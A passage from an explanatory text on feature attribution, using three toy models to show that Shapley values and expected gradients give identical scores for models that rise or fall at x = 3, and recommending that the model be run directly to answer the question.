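The score of y is also the same in all three models, because the new term does not contain y. The Shapley values with marginal draws and the expected gradients with the data as baseline are the same too. Any rule that uses only these numbers therefore gives the same answer for a model that rises at x = 3 and one that falls there.

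The single-input score is not complete in general, so the theorem as stated does not cover it, but the example shows that the conclusion still applies. It requires only a term that is zero at the explained value, has a nonzero slope there and averages zero over Q. Such a term exists for any baseline. For example, x(x − 3) works if the baseline is fixed at 0. To change the model's behavior throughout a small region around x_i, and not just its slope at x_i, Q must give some probability to values outside that region, as most baselines do.

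The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, so knowing more about the model can help. If we know that f is linear in x, a score of 8 at a distance of 2 from the baseline mean implies a slope of 4. The score is also still correct, because it measures only the average drop in output when marginal draws replace x, and that drop is 8 in all three models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. In the example, running each of the three models once more at x = 3.1 gives 15.81, 14.99 and 14.17. The first model's output has risen noticeably, the second's has barely changed and the third's has fallen.
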